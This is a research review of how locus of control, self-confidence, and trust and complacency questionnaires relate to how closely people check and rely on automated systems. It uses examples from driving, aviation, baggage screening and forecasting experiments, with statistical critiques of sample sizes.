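In 2004, Rudin-Brown and Parker published a test-track study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set time gap behind the vehicle in front. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they kept a gap of about two seconds themselves, and in the others the system kept a gap of 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. With the system on, drivers found more items in a secondary search task but took longer to respond in a hazard-detection task.

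The researchers simulated a system failure during the run with the longest gap. Drivers with an external locus of control intervened more slowly than those with an internal locus. If people who feel in control supervise less closely, the drivers with an internal locus should have been slower.

The response times do not show whether the internal drivers were watching the gap more closely or were just quicker to brake. Either way, they had more actual control over the outcome, so their belief that events depended on them was, at least here, better founded than it would have been in a slower driver.

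Neville Stanton and Mark Young used a driving simulator to test whether cruise control would change drivers' locus of control. They varied the amount of traffic and the feedback from the system, and expected drivers to feel less in control when the system was on. Drivers' workload, stress and awareness of the situation all fell, but their locus of control stayed the same. Perhaps they felt no loss of control, or perhaps the measure missed it, since locus of control is supposed to be a fairly stable trait and a good measure of it might well miss a feeling that lasts only as long as the drive. When Berberian and colleagues had people rate their sense of agency during a simulated flight, the ratings did fall as automation increased.

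### How little 18 drivers can settle

With so few drivers, only a very strong relationship can stand out from chance. By convention, researchers call a correlation significant at p = 0.05 if one at least that strong would turn up no more than one time in 20 when there is really no relationship. For n people, the smallest correlation that qualifies is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the threshold from a standard statistical table. For 18 people t is 2.12, which gives a correlation of about 0.47. Comparing two groups of nine is no easier, because their averages would have to differ by a whole standard deviation.

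| Number of people | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.47 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 113 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 244 | 0.13 | 88% |

A correlation of 0.2 between a personality scale and a single behaviour is a realistic guess. A study of 18 people would miss a correlation of that size almost nine times in ten, and when it did detect one, the estimate would be more than double the true value. With so few people, even an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from 0.04 to 0.78.

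Imprecise measurement makes matters worse, because it shrinks the correlation that researchers can expect to see:

expected r = true r × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the scale has a reliability of 0.64 and the response to one failure has a reliability of 0.5, since the same driver might react differently on another day. A true correlation of 0.2 would then appear as 0.11, and a researcher would need about 600 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting it. The test-track result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that internals supervise less.

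### Random advice in a card game

Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, used a larger sample and a much simpler task. They gave 171 volunteers Duttweiler's index and had them play a card game online. Players saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth. For 113 of the players, an arrow suggested an answer in each of ten rounds. About half of them believed the suggestions came from earlier participants, and the rest believed they came from an AI algorithm. In fact, both the suggestions and the feedback on whether a guess was correct were random.

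Players with a more internal locus of control followed the suggestions slightly less, whichever source they believed the suggestions came from. Sharan and Romano call this correlation of −0.17 significant, although they report p = 0.083. These players also reported less trust once the analysis controlled for neuroticism. The raw correlation with trust was very weak. Sharan and Romano give it as +0.10, but the regression figures make sense only if it was about −0.10, so the sign is probably a misprint.

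Following random advice is an imperfect measure of overtrust because the score counts all such choices alike. A player who follows the arrow loses almost nothing when the fourth card is a five, but an arrow pointing to "higher" is plainly bad advice when the card is a nine. Players also could not learn how good the suggestions were, because the feedback was random too.

It is unclear whether players' scores reflected the advice. If the arrow pointed each way equally often, someone who ignored it would still agree with it in about five rounds out of ten, and the scores of a group of such people would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The actual scores averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.4. That is roughly what one would expect if nobody had paid attention to the arrow, so it leaves very little in the scores for locus of control to explain.

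The choice of questionnaire may also explain part of the result. Duttweiler's index covers autonomy, self-confidence and resistance to social influence as well as beliefs about what causes events. People who describe themselves as hard to influence probably take less advice, whether or not they feel in control.

One player in the AI group with an internal locus of control wrote that he worked out his own answer before looking at the suggestion. If the two differed, he thought again but usually kept his own. He relied on the system very little but checked its answer against his own every time. A supervisor who did this at work would be reviewing every decision, so low reliance shouldn't be taken to mean low review, or the reverse.

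### Letting a computer judge skin images

In Hass's second study, 244 students looked at 100 photographs of skin, 48 of which showed cancer. For each one, they chose whether to make the diagnosis themselves or leave it to an automated system. The system diagnosed 60 of the photographs correctly, roughly the success rate of unaided students on the same images in the first study. Participants saw the correct answer after every photograph so, unlike the card players, they could learn how reliable the system was.

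Participants left 37% of the decisions to the system, and this share was almost unrelated to their locus of control. Its correlation with the internal scale was 0.055, and its correlations with the powerful others and chance scales were also close to zero. A separate questionnaire on control over one's health was no better a predictor, although the task was medical. Given the sample size, the true correlation for the internal scale probably lies between −0.07 and 0.18, so any tendency of internals to use the system less must be slight. The results of both this study and the card game are compatible with no relationship.

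Participants could not overrule the system's answer once they handed over a photograph, so the study measured their reliance on the system but not their review of its answers. Hass calculated that people would have done better to use the system on 56 of the photographs. Students were right about 67% of the photographs they kept, but they may have kept the easier ones.

Locus of control did predict some of the students' attitudes. In the first study, internals trusted automation slightly more on all three questionnaires, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.22, although Hass had expected them to trust it less. In the second, the correlation between internal scores and trust in the skin-image system was 0.19 before the main task and 0.03 after it. As Rotter's account implies, people's general beliefs no longer predicted their trust in the system once they had seen it at work on 100 photographs.

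Hass suggests that choosing to rely on automation may feel like using power instead of giving it up. That could explain why people with an internal locus of control began with more trust, but they did not then delegate more.

Finnish survey results on attitudes to AI are similarly mixed. *Interactions With Smart Machines*, Cvetkovic's 2025 summary of doctoral research, describes a survey that began with 1,226 adults in 2021 and returned to the sample three times. It covered attitudes to AI in twelve fields, from medicine to dating services, and an internal locus of control went with more positive attitudes in only some of them. The survey did not measure how closely people check AI output, and a person who welcomes AI in medicine might still want a doctor to check every result.

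### Why internals might not check less

Sharan and Romano attribute their result to internals being self-reliant and wanting to be in charge of their decisions. If so, internals might supervise closely because they prefer to do the work themselves, even if their sense of control is inflated.

The skin-image study allows a rough test of whether a general wish for control keeps people from delegating. Participants completed a questionnaire about how much they like to have control, with statements about preferring to lead and disliking being told what to do. If this general wish reduced delegation, participants with high scores should have given the system fewer photographs, but the correlation was only 0.04. The wish to master this particular task correlated much more strongly with use of the system, at −0.61. However, participants reported that wish after the task, when they already knew how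 many photographs they had kept for themselves.

The same questionnaire includes a statement about checking everything on a car before a long trip, so its designers evidently expected people who want control to check carefully. This is the opposite of the worry that people who feel in control will check less, and it is plausible for people who know they keep control only by checking.

A better explanation is that these scales do not measure illusory control. Suppose two drivers both strongly agree that avoiding accidents depends on how well they drive, but only one of them would brake in time if the cruise control failed. They get the same score on the questionnaire, but only the driver who would not brake in time has an illusion of control.

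The results are therefore evidence against the simple claim that people who feel in charge of their lives supervise less. They provide much less evidence about people who overestimate their control over a particular system.

### Confidence in doing the task

Self-confidence is more specific than locus of control, and psychologists often use the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can carry out a given task. Lee and Moray had already proposed that operators weigh this belief against their trust in the automation. In 1994 they developed the idea into a simple difference:

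preference for automatic control = trust − self-confidence

As Hass describes the model, operators use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take manual control when their self-confidence is greater. Under this model, an operator who rates trust at 8 out of 10 and self-confidence at 9 would work by hand, while one who rates them at 3 and 2 would use the automation. A researcher who measured only trust would predict the opposite. Prinzel's NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), adds that Lee and Moray found large differences between individuals.

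In later work with colleagues, which Hass also reviews, trust changed with a system's reliability but self-confidence did not. Operators can therefore be expected to move towards manual control when a system becomes less reliable, as their trust in it falls. But skills fade with disuse, as Bainbridge warned, and if self-confidence fades more slowly, an operator may take over a task that they can no longer do well.

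In the skin-image study, self-confidence in the task predicted use of the system much better than general self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle whatever comes along. General self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.01 with use, while two questions about self-confidence in the task had correlations of −0.43 and −0.36. But participants answered these two questions after the task as well, so either could have caused the other. Confident people may have kept more photographs, or people who kept more may have gained confidence from the practice.

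Lee and Moray's difference between trust in automation and self-confidence predicts whether the operator or the automation will do the work, which is distinct from how closely the operator will supervise. An operator who takes manual control temporarily has no automation to check in that part of the job, while one who leaves the automation on may watch every reading or none. Self-confidence in doing a task also differs from confidence in catching a system's mistakes, which matters most for a supervisor who cannot take manual control.

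### Confidence in monitoring

Prinzel measured something closer to that belief. Thirty people, most of them student pilots, watched pairs of lines on a screen for half an hour and pressed a key whenever the lines were slightly taller than usual. They then rated their confidence in doing such a task, without being told how they had done. Prinzel split them at the median into high and low self-efficacy groups. The two groups detected the taller lines about equally well, so they differed more in confidence than in measured ability.

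A week later, participants did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, managed fuel levels and supervised an automated system that corrected engine faults. In some sessions, the system caught 14 of every 16 faults. In others, it alternated between catching 14 and 9. When it missed a fault, the "OK" light stayed green, and participants had ten seconds to notice the only sign, a pointer that had moved away from the centre of its gauge.

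The confident group did better. Prinzel scored detection as

A′ = (proportion of faults caught + 1 − proportion of false alarms) / 2

so that 0.5 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect. The high group averaged 0.89 and the low group 0.74. If both groups had raised false alarms 2% of the time, these scores would mean that the high group caught about 80% of the missed faults and the low group about 50%. The low group did worst when the automation's reliability was constant, the condition in which earlier experiments had found the most complacency.

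This result contradicts the claim that confidence leads to less checking, and the belief involved is much closer to perceived control than anything in Levenson's scales. It fits the earlier example of the clerk whose overconfidence in a full check made the check seem more worthwhile. People who doubt that they will spot a fault have less reason to look for one. But the simulation measured whether people caught faults, not how often they looked at the gauges, so the confident group may have looked just as often as the others and noticed more.

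The reported statistics imply that being in the high or low group accounted for about 90% of the differences between participants in detection. Personality and confidence questionnaires almost never predict behaviour so well, and the two groups had performed similarly on the earlier monitoring task. Some of the gap between the groups may be real, but each had only 15 people, so the finding needs a larger replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

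Confidence also had a disadvantage when the workload was high. Participants could then hand the joystick task to the automation, and 87% of the low group did so, but nobody in the high group did. Prinzel writes that the low group then performed better than the high group, probably because handing over one task left more attention for the gauges, though the report gives no separate detection scores for high workload. Similarly, a confident benefits clerk might open every file carefully on a quiet day, but refuse help with the telephone on a busy one and miss errors that a less confident colleague would have had time to find.

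## Trust and complacency scales and how much people check

A clerk who seldom opens a file may be confident of spotting errors without it, or may think there are hardly any errors to spot. Questionnaires on locus of control and self-confidence measure only people's beliefs about themselves. Trust questionnaires measure beliefs about the system, and complacency questionnaires cover attitudes to automation in general. Researchers have mostly found weak links between people's answers and their behaviour, and they more often recorded whether people relied on the system than whether they checked its work. If the answers did predict behaviour, an employer could use a short questionnaire to find out who was likely to stop checking.

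### What the questionnaires ask

The most cited trust questionnaire is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. After working with a system, people rate 12 statements about it on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust and others distrust, and researchers can combine the ratings into one score or score trust and distrust separately. If they combine them, a new clerk who has no opinion yet may get the same middling score as an experienced one who trusts the system with salaried claimants but distrusts it with the self-employed.

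Propensity-to-trust scales measure how readily a person trusts machines in general. The Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire, published by Jessup and colleagues in 2019, has six statements that people rate from 1 to 5. It measures the general trust a clerk has before using a particular system, whereas the checklist measures the clerk's current trust in that system.

Other scales follow Lee and See in dividing trust by what it is based on. Performance-based trust rests on how well the system does its job, process-based trust on how it works, and purpose-based trust on what its designers built it for. The clerk might have seen the system get a thousand claims right without knowing how it reads a payslip. Yamani, Long and colleagues analysed people's answers to existing trust scales and concluded that the scales measure two different things (*Multilevel confirmatory factor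 analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, 2024). A result from one trust scale may therefore not hold for another.

Complacency potential is a person's general tendency towards complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first scale for it in 1993. They started with about 100 statements, kept 16 and tested them on 139 people. The statements mention particular devices. One, for example, is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Drzakowski (2005) points out in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* that such statements measure trust in automation generally and probably also reflect people's past experience with it. People who trust automation in general may still check what a particular machine does.

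Some of the scale's statements are also outdated, referring to video recorders and library card catalogues. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley replaced them with newer examples, such as not taking a receipt when paying by card for petrol. Radley expected frequent users of these technologies to score higher on complacency, but among 99 students they did so in only 2 of 24 comparisons, about one more than expected by chance.

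In a study published in 2019, Merritt and colleagues gave the 1993 statements to 475 online workers. The scale is supposed to have four parts, but three of them had an internal consistency below 0.4, compared with 0.85 or more in the original sample. The team wrote ten new statements that name no particular technology. Five are about using automation to ease a heavy workload, and five are about monitoring, for example whether constantly watching an automated system is a waste of time. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.14, so people who are happy to hand work to a machine don't necessarily think they can stop watching it.

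The same workers then imagined being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and rated how often they would monitor the automation. Those who thought monitoring was unnecessary said they would do less of it, with a correlation of −0.38. The study's summary gives the correlation as −0.42, but that is a regression coefficient. Neither the workload statements nor the 1993 scale correlated significantly with the workers' ratings.

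This correlation is weak evidence about complacency, because the participants didn't monitor any automation. Someone who has just agreed that watching automation is a waste of time will probably also say they wouldn't watch it much, so the correlation may largely reflect people's wish to be consistent. Still, it suggests that a questionnaire meant to measure checking should include questions about checking, and the 1993 scale has few of them.

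### Trust and reliance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both people's trust in an automated system and their dependence (reliance) on it. On average, people who trusted the automation more were only slightly more likely to depend on it.

Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, includes an earlier version of the review and gives an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance. At that value, trust would account for about 2% of the differences between people in reliance. Its discussion section gives the average as 0.13, and weighting the listed correlations by number of participants gives slightly more than 0.16, but these differences hardly matter.

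The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. Some of that spread is chance. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with only six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. Some of the spread may also come from mixing different behaviours, which the table separates. The table's averages are new calculations from Patton's list, weighted by the number of participants.

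| Behaviour compared with trust | Correlations | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the system's alarms or advice | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Accepting that all is well when the system gives no alarm | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Switching the system on | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Monitoring the system | 4 | −0.41 to 0.35 | −0.04 |

Accepting that all is well is the behaviour most relevant to silent faults, which trigger no alarm. All nine of its correlations with trust are positive, a more consistent result than for the other behaviours. The link is still weak, and several of the nine correlations come from the same participants, so they are not all independent.

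Three of the negative correlations for switching the system on come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, which had 18 participants. Their later model suggests that trust alone predicts so little because self-confidence also matters.

#### Differences between people and changes in one person

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. When reliability rose, people trusted and depended on the system more, although their trust ratings rose about twice as fast as their dependence. This is compatible with the low correlation, which compares people with one another, because these experiments measured the effect of changing the system.

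In an invented example, three clerks rate their trust in a benefits system out of 10 before and after their office installs a better version. Their ratings rise twice as fast as the share of claims they approve without opening the file.

| Clerk | Trust before | Files unopened before | Trust after | Files unopened after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60% | 6 | 70% |
| B | 6 | 40% | 8 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 60% | 10 | 70% |

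All three clerks trust the new version more and open fewer files. Yet the correlation across clerks between trust and unopened files is zero, both before and after the change. Clerk B may be cautious by temperament or may have a manager who audits the files, and neither changes with the software.

Trust scales therefore seem more useful to a manager who wants to know whether an upgrade will reduce checking than to one who wants to know which clerk checks least. But trust and reliance can rise together without trust causing the reliance. A clerk might open fewer files because the last fifty contained no mistakes, and report more trust for the same reason.

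Patton cites several statistical analyses in which trust explained part of the effect of reliability on dependence. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust can explain this effect only if operators clearly have a choice about whether to depend on the system and risk something by doing so. Many laboratory tasks involve little risk, since a student who misses a fault loses a few points at most. If Chancey and Handley are right, such tasks tend to understate the importance of trust.

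### Seventeen army aviators

Pilots have more experience with automation than students do, so their trust might predict their behaviour better. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who had flown nearly 2,200 hours on average. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* is their November 2025 report from the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory.

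Each aviator completed four computer trials of about five minutes each. In each trial they did four jobs at once: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring the state of a system. They could hand any of these jobs to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on a job fell below a set level. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

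The aviators answered the six-statement questionnaire on general trust before they began and filled in Jian and colleagues' checklist after each trial. Ranes and colleagues recorded whether the aviators switched the automation on by choice (delegation) or after a prompt (compliance), and how much of the time it was on (reliance).

Aviators who trusted automation more in general also reported more trust in this particular system (p = 0.047). However, neither kind of trust significantly predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they chose to delegate or whether they followed the prompts (p-values from 0.386 to 0.990).

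The type of task predicted delegation much better. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They tended to accept prompts when they felt busy, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

The automation's reliability made no clear difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both 70% and 90% reliability seemed good enough to the aviators, who may also have had trouble noticing the difference in a five-minute trial with four jobs to do.

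#### Choosing and being prompted

Delegation was more strongly associated with time on automation (coefficient 0.309) than compliance was (0.193). Ranes and colleagues conclude that feeling in charge encourages people to keep using automation. If so, perceived control would increase reliance, which is relevant to the concern that people who feel in control leave too much to the system.

A simpler explanation is that an aviator can delegate a job in the first few seconds, while a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, when less of the trial remains. Automation that someone switches on earlier will run for longer even if nobody feels more in charge. The difference between the two coefficients is also uncertain, since a rough test that treats them as independent gives p = 0.08. Ranes and colleagues did not ask the aviators how much control they felt they had.

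#### Use without a measure of review

The aviators' reliance scores do not show how closely they watched the automation. Aviators scored better when they used the automation more, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this is because the aviators kept monitoring it. That is plausible, though operating the automation panel and deciding what to delegate also take effort. The team recorded eye movements, which might have shown whether monitoring was the reason, but did not analyse them for the report.

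The sample is too small to show that trust makes no difference. Each aviator had only one score for general trust, and with 17 people a simple correlation must reach 0.48 to be significant. The repeated trials give somewhat more information about current trust. A weak relationship of the size Patton found would very probably have gone undetected.

### Trust and watching

Far fewer studies have compared trust with how much people check. Patton lists four correlations between trust and monitoring, which average −0.14. Without one of the studies, the average is −0.31, which suggests that people who trust a system more watch it less. Patton therefore proposes that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

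The figure of −0.31 comes from only 41 people. Two of the three correlations behind it, −0.25 and −0.27, come from the same 35 participants, and neither is significant, since a sample of that size requires a correlation of about −0.33. The third, −0.41, comes from six people.

The study that Patton left out is arguably the most relevant to the clerk. Its 45 participants could reveal additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, much as a clerk can open a file. Those who trusted the automation more revealed information more often, with a correlation of 0.35. Patton excluded the study because revealing information and interpreting it takes more effort than glancing at a display. That is a good reason to treat monitoring and verification separately, but it leaves only one result on verification, and that result runs contrary to the worry that trust makes people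 check less. People who checked the suggestions may have found them correct and so trusted the system more.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three of the researchers' own earlier experiments, which had tracked where people looked. People with more performance-based trust looked less often at the automated task. The researchers found no such relationship for process-based or purpose-based trust. This makes sense, because performance-based trust is the kind most closely tied to how many errors people expect, and people can know why the designers built a system without knowing much about how often it fails.

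Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also found that people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. This result and the eye-tracking result support each other, although the measures differ slightly because effective monitoring depends on noticing faults as well as looking for them.

Workload, as well as trust, affects how much people check an automated system. In one experiment that Patton describes, participants looked less at the automated task when their workload increased, although their trust stayed the same. In another, a higher workload reduced both their trust and the time they spent looking. If trust were the main influence, people who trusted the system less should have watched it more. A busy clerk, for example, may stop opening files even while growing more suspicious of the system. Both results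 fit Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on competing tasks.

### Complacency potential in a baggage-screening task

If complacency potential scales measure what their name suggests, people with high scores should check less. Drzakowski tested this with 253 students who screened X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives in a 20-minute task. About 30% of the images contained a weapon. An automatic detector could recommend whether to search or clear each bag, and its recommendations were right 85% of the time for some students and 65% for others.

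At first the students could choose whether to use the detector, but they used it too little for Drzakowski to study how they monitored it. She therefore made it run on every bag for about half of the participants. She scored their monitoring by how often they disagreed with the detector and by the share of its wrong recommendations they rejected.

Complacency potential, measured with the 1993 scale, correlated at 0.00 with the number of all disagreements and at −0.06 with the number of correct ones. It predicted how much students trusted the detector before the task (0.23), but its correlation with their trust afterwards was close to zero. Hass later found the same pattern with locus of control and students' trust in the skin-image system.

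The results for trust depend on when Drzakowski measured it. Trust before the task did not significantly predict how many of the detector's mistakes students rejected (a standardised coefficient of −0.15, p = 0.11), but students who reported more trust after the task had rejected fewer mistakes (−0.36, p < 0.01). Rejecting mistakes may have lowered students' trust, since a student who has just caught the detector in a series of mistakes has good reason to trust it less. The second result alone therefore doesn't show that trusting students were careless.

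Among the students who could choose whether to use the detector, those with more trust before the task asked for its recommendations more often (0.32, p < 0.01). But trust did not clearly predict whether people would reject a bad recommendation. The decisions to use a system and to question it may have different causes.

Disagreement, like other counts of errors caught, also depends on both how much students reviewed and how well, which would make any relationship between complacency potential and careful checking harder to detect.

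Eye tracking avoids that problem. Psychologists working on selection tests for German pilots and air traffic controllers had people watch a simulated flow of air traffic under automatic control and then direct the traffic by hand. Participants' complacency potential had no effect on their monitoring, as measured by eye movements, or on how well they directed the traffic afterward.

*An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001) provides some evidence on the other side. It concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. That conclusion covers complacency potential, proneness to boredom and proneness to everyday mental slips together, so it doesn't specifically support the complacency scale.

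The baggage and air-traffic experiments are older than the 2019 monitoring statements, so they are evidence only against the earlier approach. The newer statements may do better, but so far the support for them comes from people's predictions about themselves. To test them properly, researchers would have to collect the answers first and then watch the same people supervise a system.

### Why a real link can look weak

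A low correlation does not always mean a weak relationship, and the formula used earlier for locus of control applies to trust as well. Suppose that trust and checking have a true correlation of 0.40 in strength. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, which is good. The behavioural measure is a person's response to one fault, with a reliability of 0.40. The researcher can then expect to see

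0.40 × √(0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.23

The correlation has shrunk by nearly half. A study would need about 150 people for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining correlation, and a study of 17 would detect it about one time in seven.

A better questionnaire would help only a little. Even with perfect reliability, it would raise the expected correlation to just 0.25. Researchers gain more by observing each person several times, since the accidents of a single moment then partly cancel out. If one observation has a reliability of 0.40, the average of k observations has a reliability of

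0.40k / (1 + 0.40(k − 1))

| Faults per person | Reliability of the behavioural measure | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 151 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 68 |

The first fault in an experiment can surprise a supervisor who trusts the system, but by the fourth, everyone knows that the system fails and may be watching for it. An experiment with ten faults can therefore measure alertness precisely and still miss the complacency that existed before the first. Counting how often people look at the system or open a file during normal running avoids this problem because it doesn't require any faults.

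Measurement error can account for only part of the weakness of the link between trust and reliance. Under the same assumptions, Patton's average correlation of 0.15 between the two would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27. That is not negligible, but it would still leave more than 90% of the variation in reliance between people unexplained.

Other flaws in a study can make a link look stronger than it is. The students in Drzakowski's study rated their trust after they had seen the detector's mistakes, and the online workers in Merritt's study reported their attitudes and their imagined behaviour on the same questionnaire. Correcting such results for measurement error would exaggerate them further.

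### High trust and overtrust

Researchers need to know how reliable a system is before they can identify overtrust. Without that information, even a strong correlation between trust and checking would not show that trusting people check too little.

Two hypothetical benefits offices use different software. In the first, the software gets 2 claims in 100 wrong, and the clerk believes it gets 3 wrong and rates their trust at 6 out of 7. In the second, the software gets 10 in 100 wrong, and the clerk believes it gets 6 wrong and rates their trust at 5. The second clerk trusts the software less, but is the only one who overtrusts it. A manager who compared the two ratings would mistakenly warn the first clerk.

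Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability. The checklist of Jian and colleagues cannot measure it directly, even when the experimenter knows the reliability exactly. Ranes and colleagues set their automation's reliability at 70% and 90%, but no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to either figure. Asking people how many errors they expect in a hundred decisions and comparing their answers with the true number would be more informative. This would capture only the part of trust that concerns how often the system fails, but that part matters most for deciding whether to check.

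According to Patton, people in experiments more often underestimate a system's reliability than overestimate it. They reject good advice, so person and machine together often do worse than the machine would alone. If a system is right 90% of the time and one participant believes 70% while another believes 88%, the more trusting participant is also more accurate, and it may be sensible for that person to check less. But these experiments often use systems that make frequent mistakes, and people may judge a system that fails once a year differently.

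Patton doubts that calibrating trust will do much to correct how people use automation, because trust is only weakly related to how much they depend on it. Calibration may still matter for operators, since those who have to depend on a system they distrust may feel stressed and watch it so closely that other tasks suffer. But the evidence for a weak relationship comes from comparisons between people, so a given person might still check more after learning that the system is worse than they thought.

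What people know about a system's particular weaknesses may matter more than how much they trust it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, put 26 drivers in a simulator, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control in their own cars. They came upon a stationary vehicle in their motorway lane, once while driving manually and once with cruise control that failed to deal with it. The risk of a collision was higher with cruise control, both for drivers who already used it and for those who didn't.

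Drivers' trust in the system did not affect how they reacted. Among the experienced users, however, the safety margin was strongly related to their understanding of what cruise control does in such a situation. A sample of 26 drivers could have revealed only a fairly strong effect of trust, but it was enough to show the link with understanding.

After the failure, the drivers understood the system better and trusted it just as much as before. This could mean they had learned nothing about trust, but it could also be reasonable, because a driver who now knows that cruise control may not stop for a stationary vehicle can watch for that danger and rely on the system for the rest of the journey. Similarly, a clerk who learns that the benefits system confuses last year's payslips with this year's knows which files to open and can trust the system as much as before with the others.

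## Experiments that give supervisors more control or responsibility

Suppose that clerks who feel in control of a benefits system open fewer files than their colleagues. Feeling in control may have made them careless. Or opening few files may make them feel in control, because they see few errors and have little reason to doubt it. Something else, such as experience, may also affect both.

In a hypothetical office with 50 experienced clerks and 50 new ones, experienced clerks open 20% of files and new clerks open 60%, however much control they feel. Forty of the experienced clerks feel in control, but only ten of the new ones do. The clerks who feel in control therefore open 28% of files on average, and the rest open 52%. Feeling in control seems to cut checking almost in half, although it has no effect in this office.

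Random assignment removes this problem. If the office draws lots to decide which half of the clerks may change the amounts the system proposes, each half will contain about the same number of experienced clerks. If one half then opens far fewer files, the cause is almost certainly the new power.

However, random assignment determines only who gets more control. The worry about perceived control is that having more control makes people feel more in control, and that this feeling makes them review less. A new power can change how much people review without changing how they feel. For example, a clerk who can correct a payment amount has more reason to look for errors than one who can only watch the payment go out. To show that control affects review through this feeling, researchers have to measure the control they give, how much control people feel they have, and how much they review.

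### The right to change a forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output.

In the first of three experiments, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American school students had ranked on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, and their bonus depended on their accuracy. They could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. That rose to 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% among those who could overrule 10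 of the 20.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the change that people could make.

| Largest change allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

The right to move a forecast by 2 percentiles gives people very little actual control over a model that is off by 17.5 on average. Even someone who always moved the forecast in the right direction would only reduce the average error to 15.5. A person who expected to be off by 12 without the model would still have no reason to use it, but might use it if they could move its forecasts by 10. If people had cared only about accuracy, the larger allowance should therefore have attracted more of them, but it made no detectable difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some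 control over the outcome but don't particularly want more.

The researchers did not ask people how much control they felt, so this preference may not reflect an illusion of control, although it looks like one. People can enjoy having a say without believing that it achieves much. The preference also extends to forecasts made by humans. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, being allowed to make small changes raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

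In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. In the first round, people who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the method than people who had to accept them, though not clearly more confident in it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not.

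Of the results in these three experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the worry that control makes people stop intervening. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they did not find out how inaccurate their own forecasts would be, which may explain part of the difference. Choosing the model was also sensible, because in the second round people who used it alone were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, compared with 20.25 for people who could change its forecasts without limit and 24.5 for people who relied on their own judgement. Those averages compare people who chose different methods, but nothing in them suggests that people trusted the model too much.

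Dietvorst and colleagues measured reliance, satisfaction and confidence, but not whether people reviewed the facts they were given. All nine facts about each student were on the screen from the start, so people didn't have to open anything, and there was no record of what they had read. In the third experiment, the right to make changes may even have increased people's attention, since those with that right had to enter an answer for each student while the others only looked at the model's.

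### A person who can overrule the system

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task with 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants chose between forecasts from the algorithm and from another person. The two sets were nearly identical, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. For 108 participants, the chosen forecast automatically became their answer. The other 184 saw each forecast first and could submit it or change it as much as they liked, an arrangement called a human in the loop.

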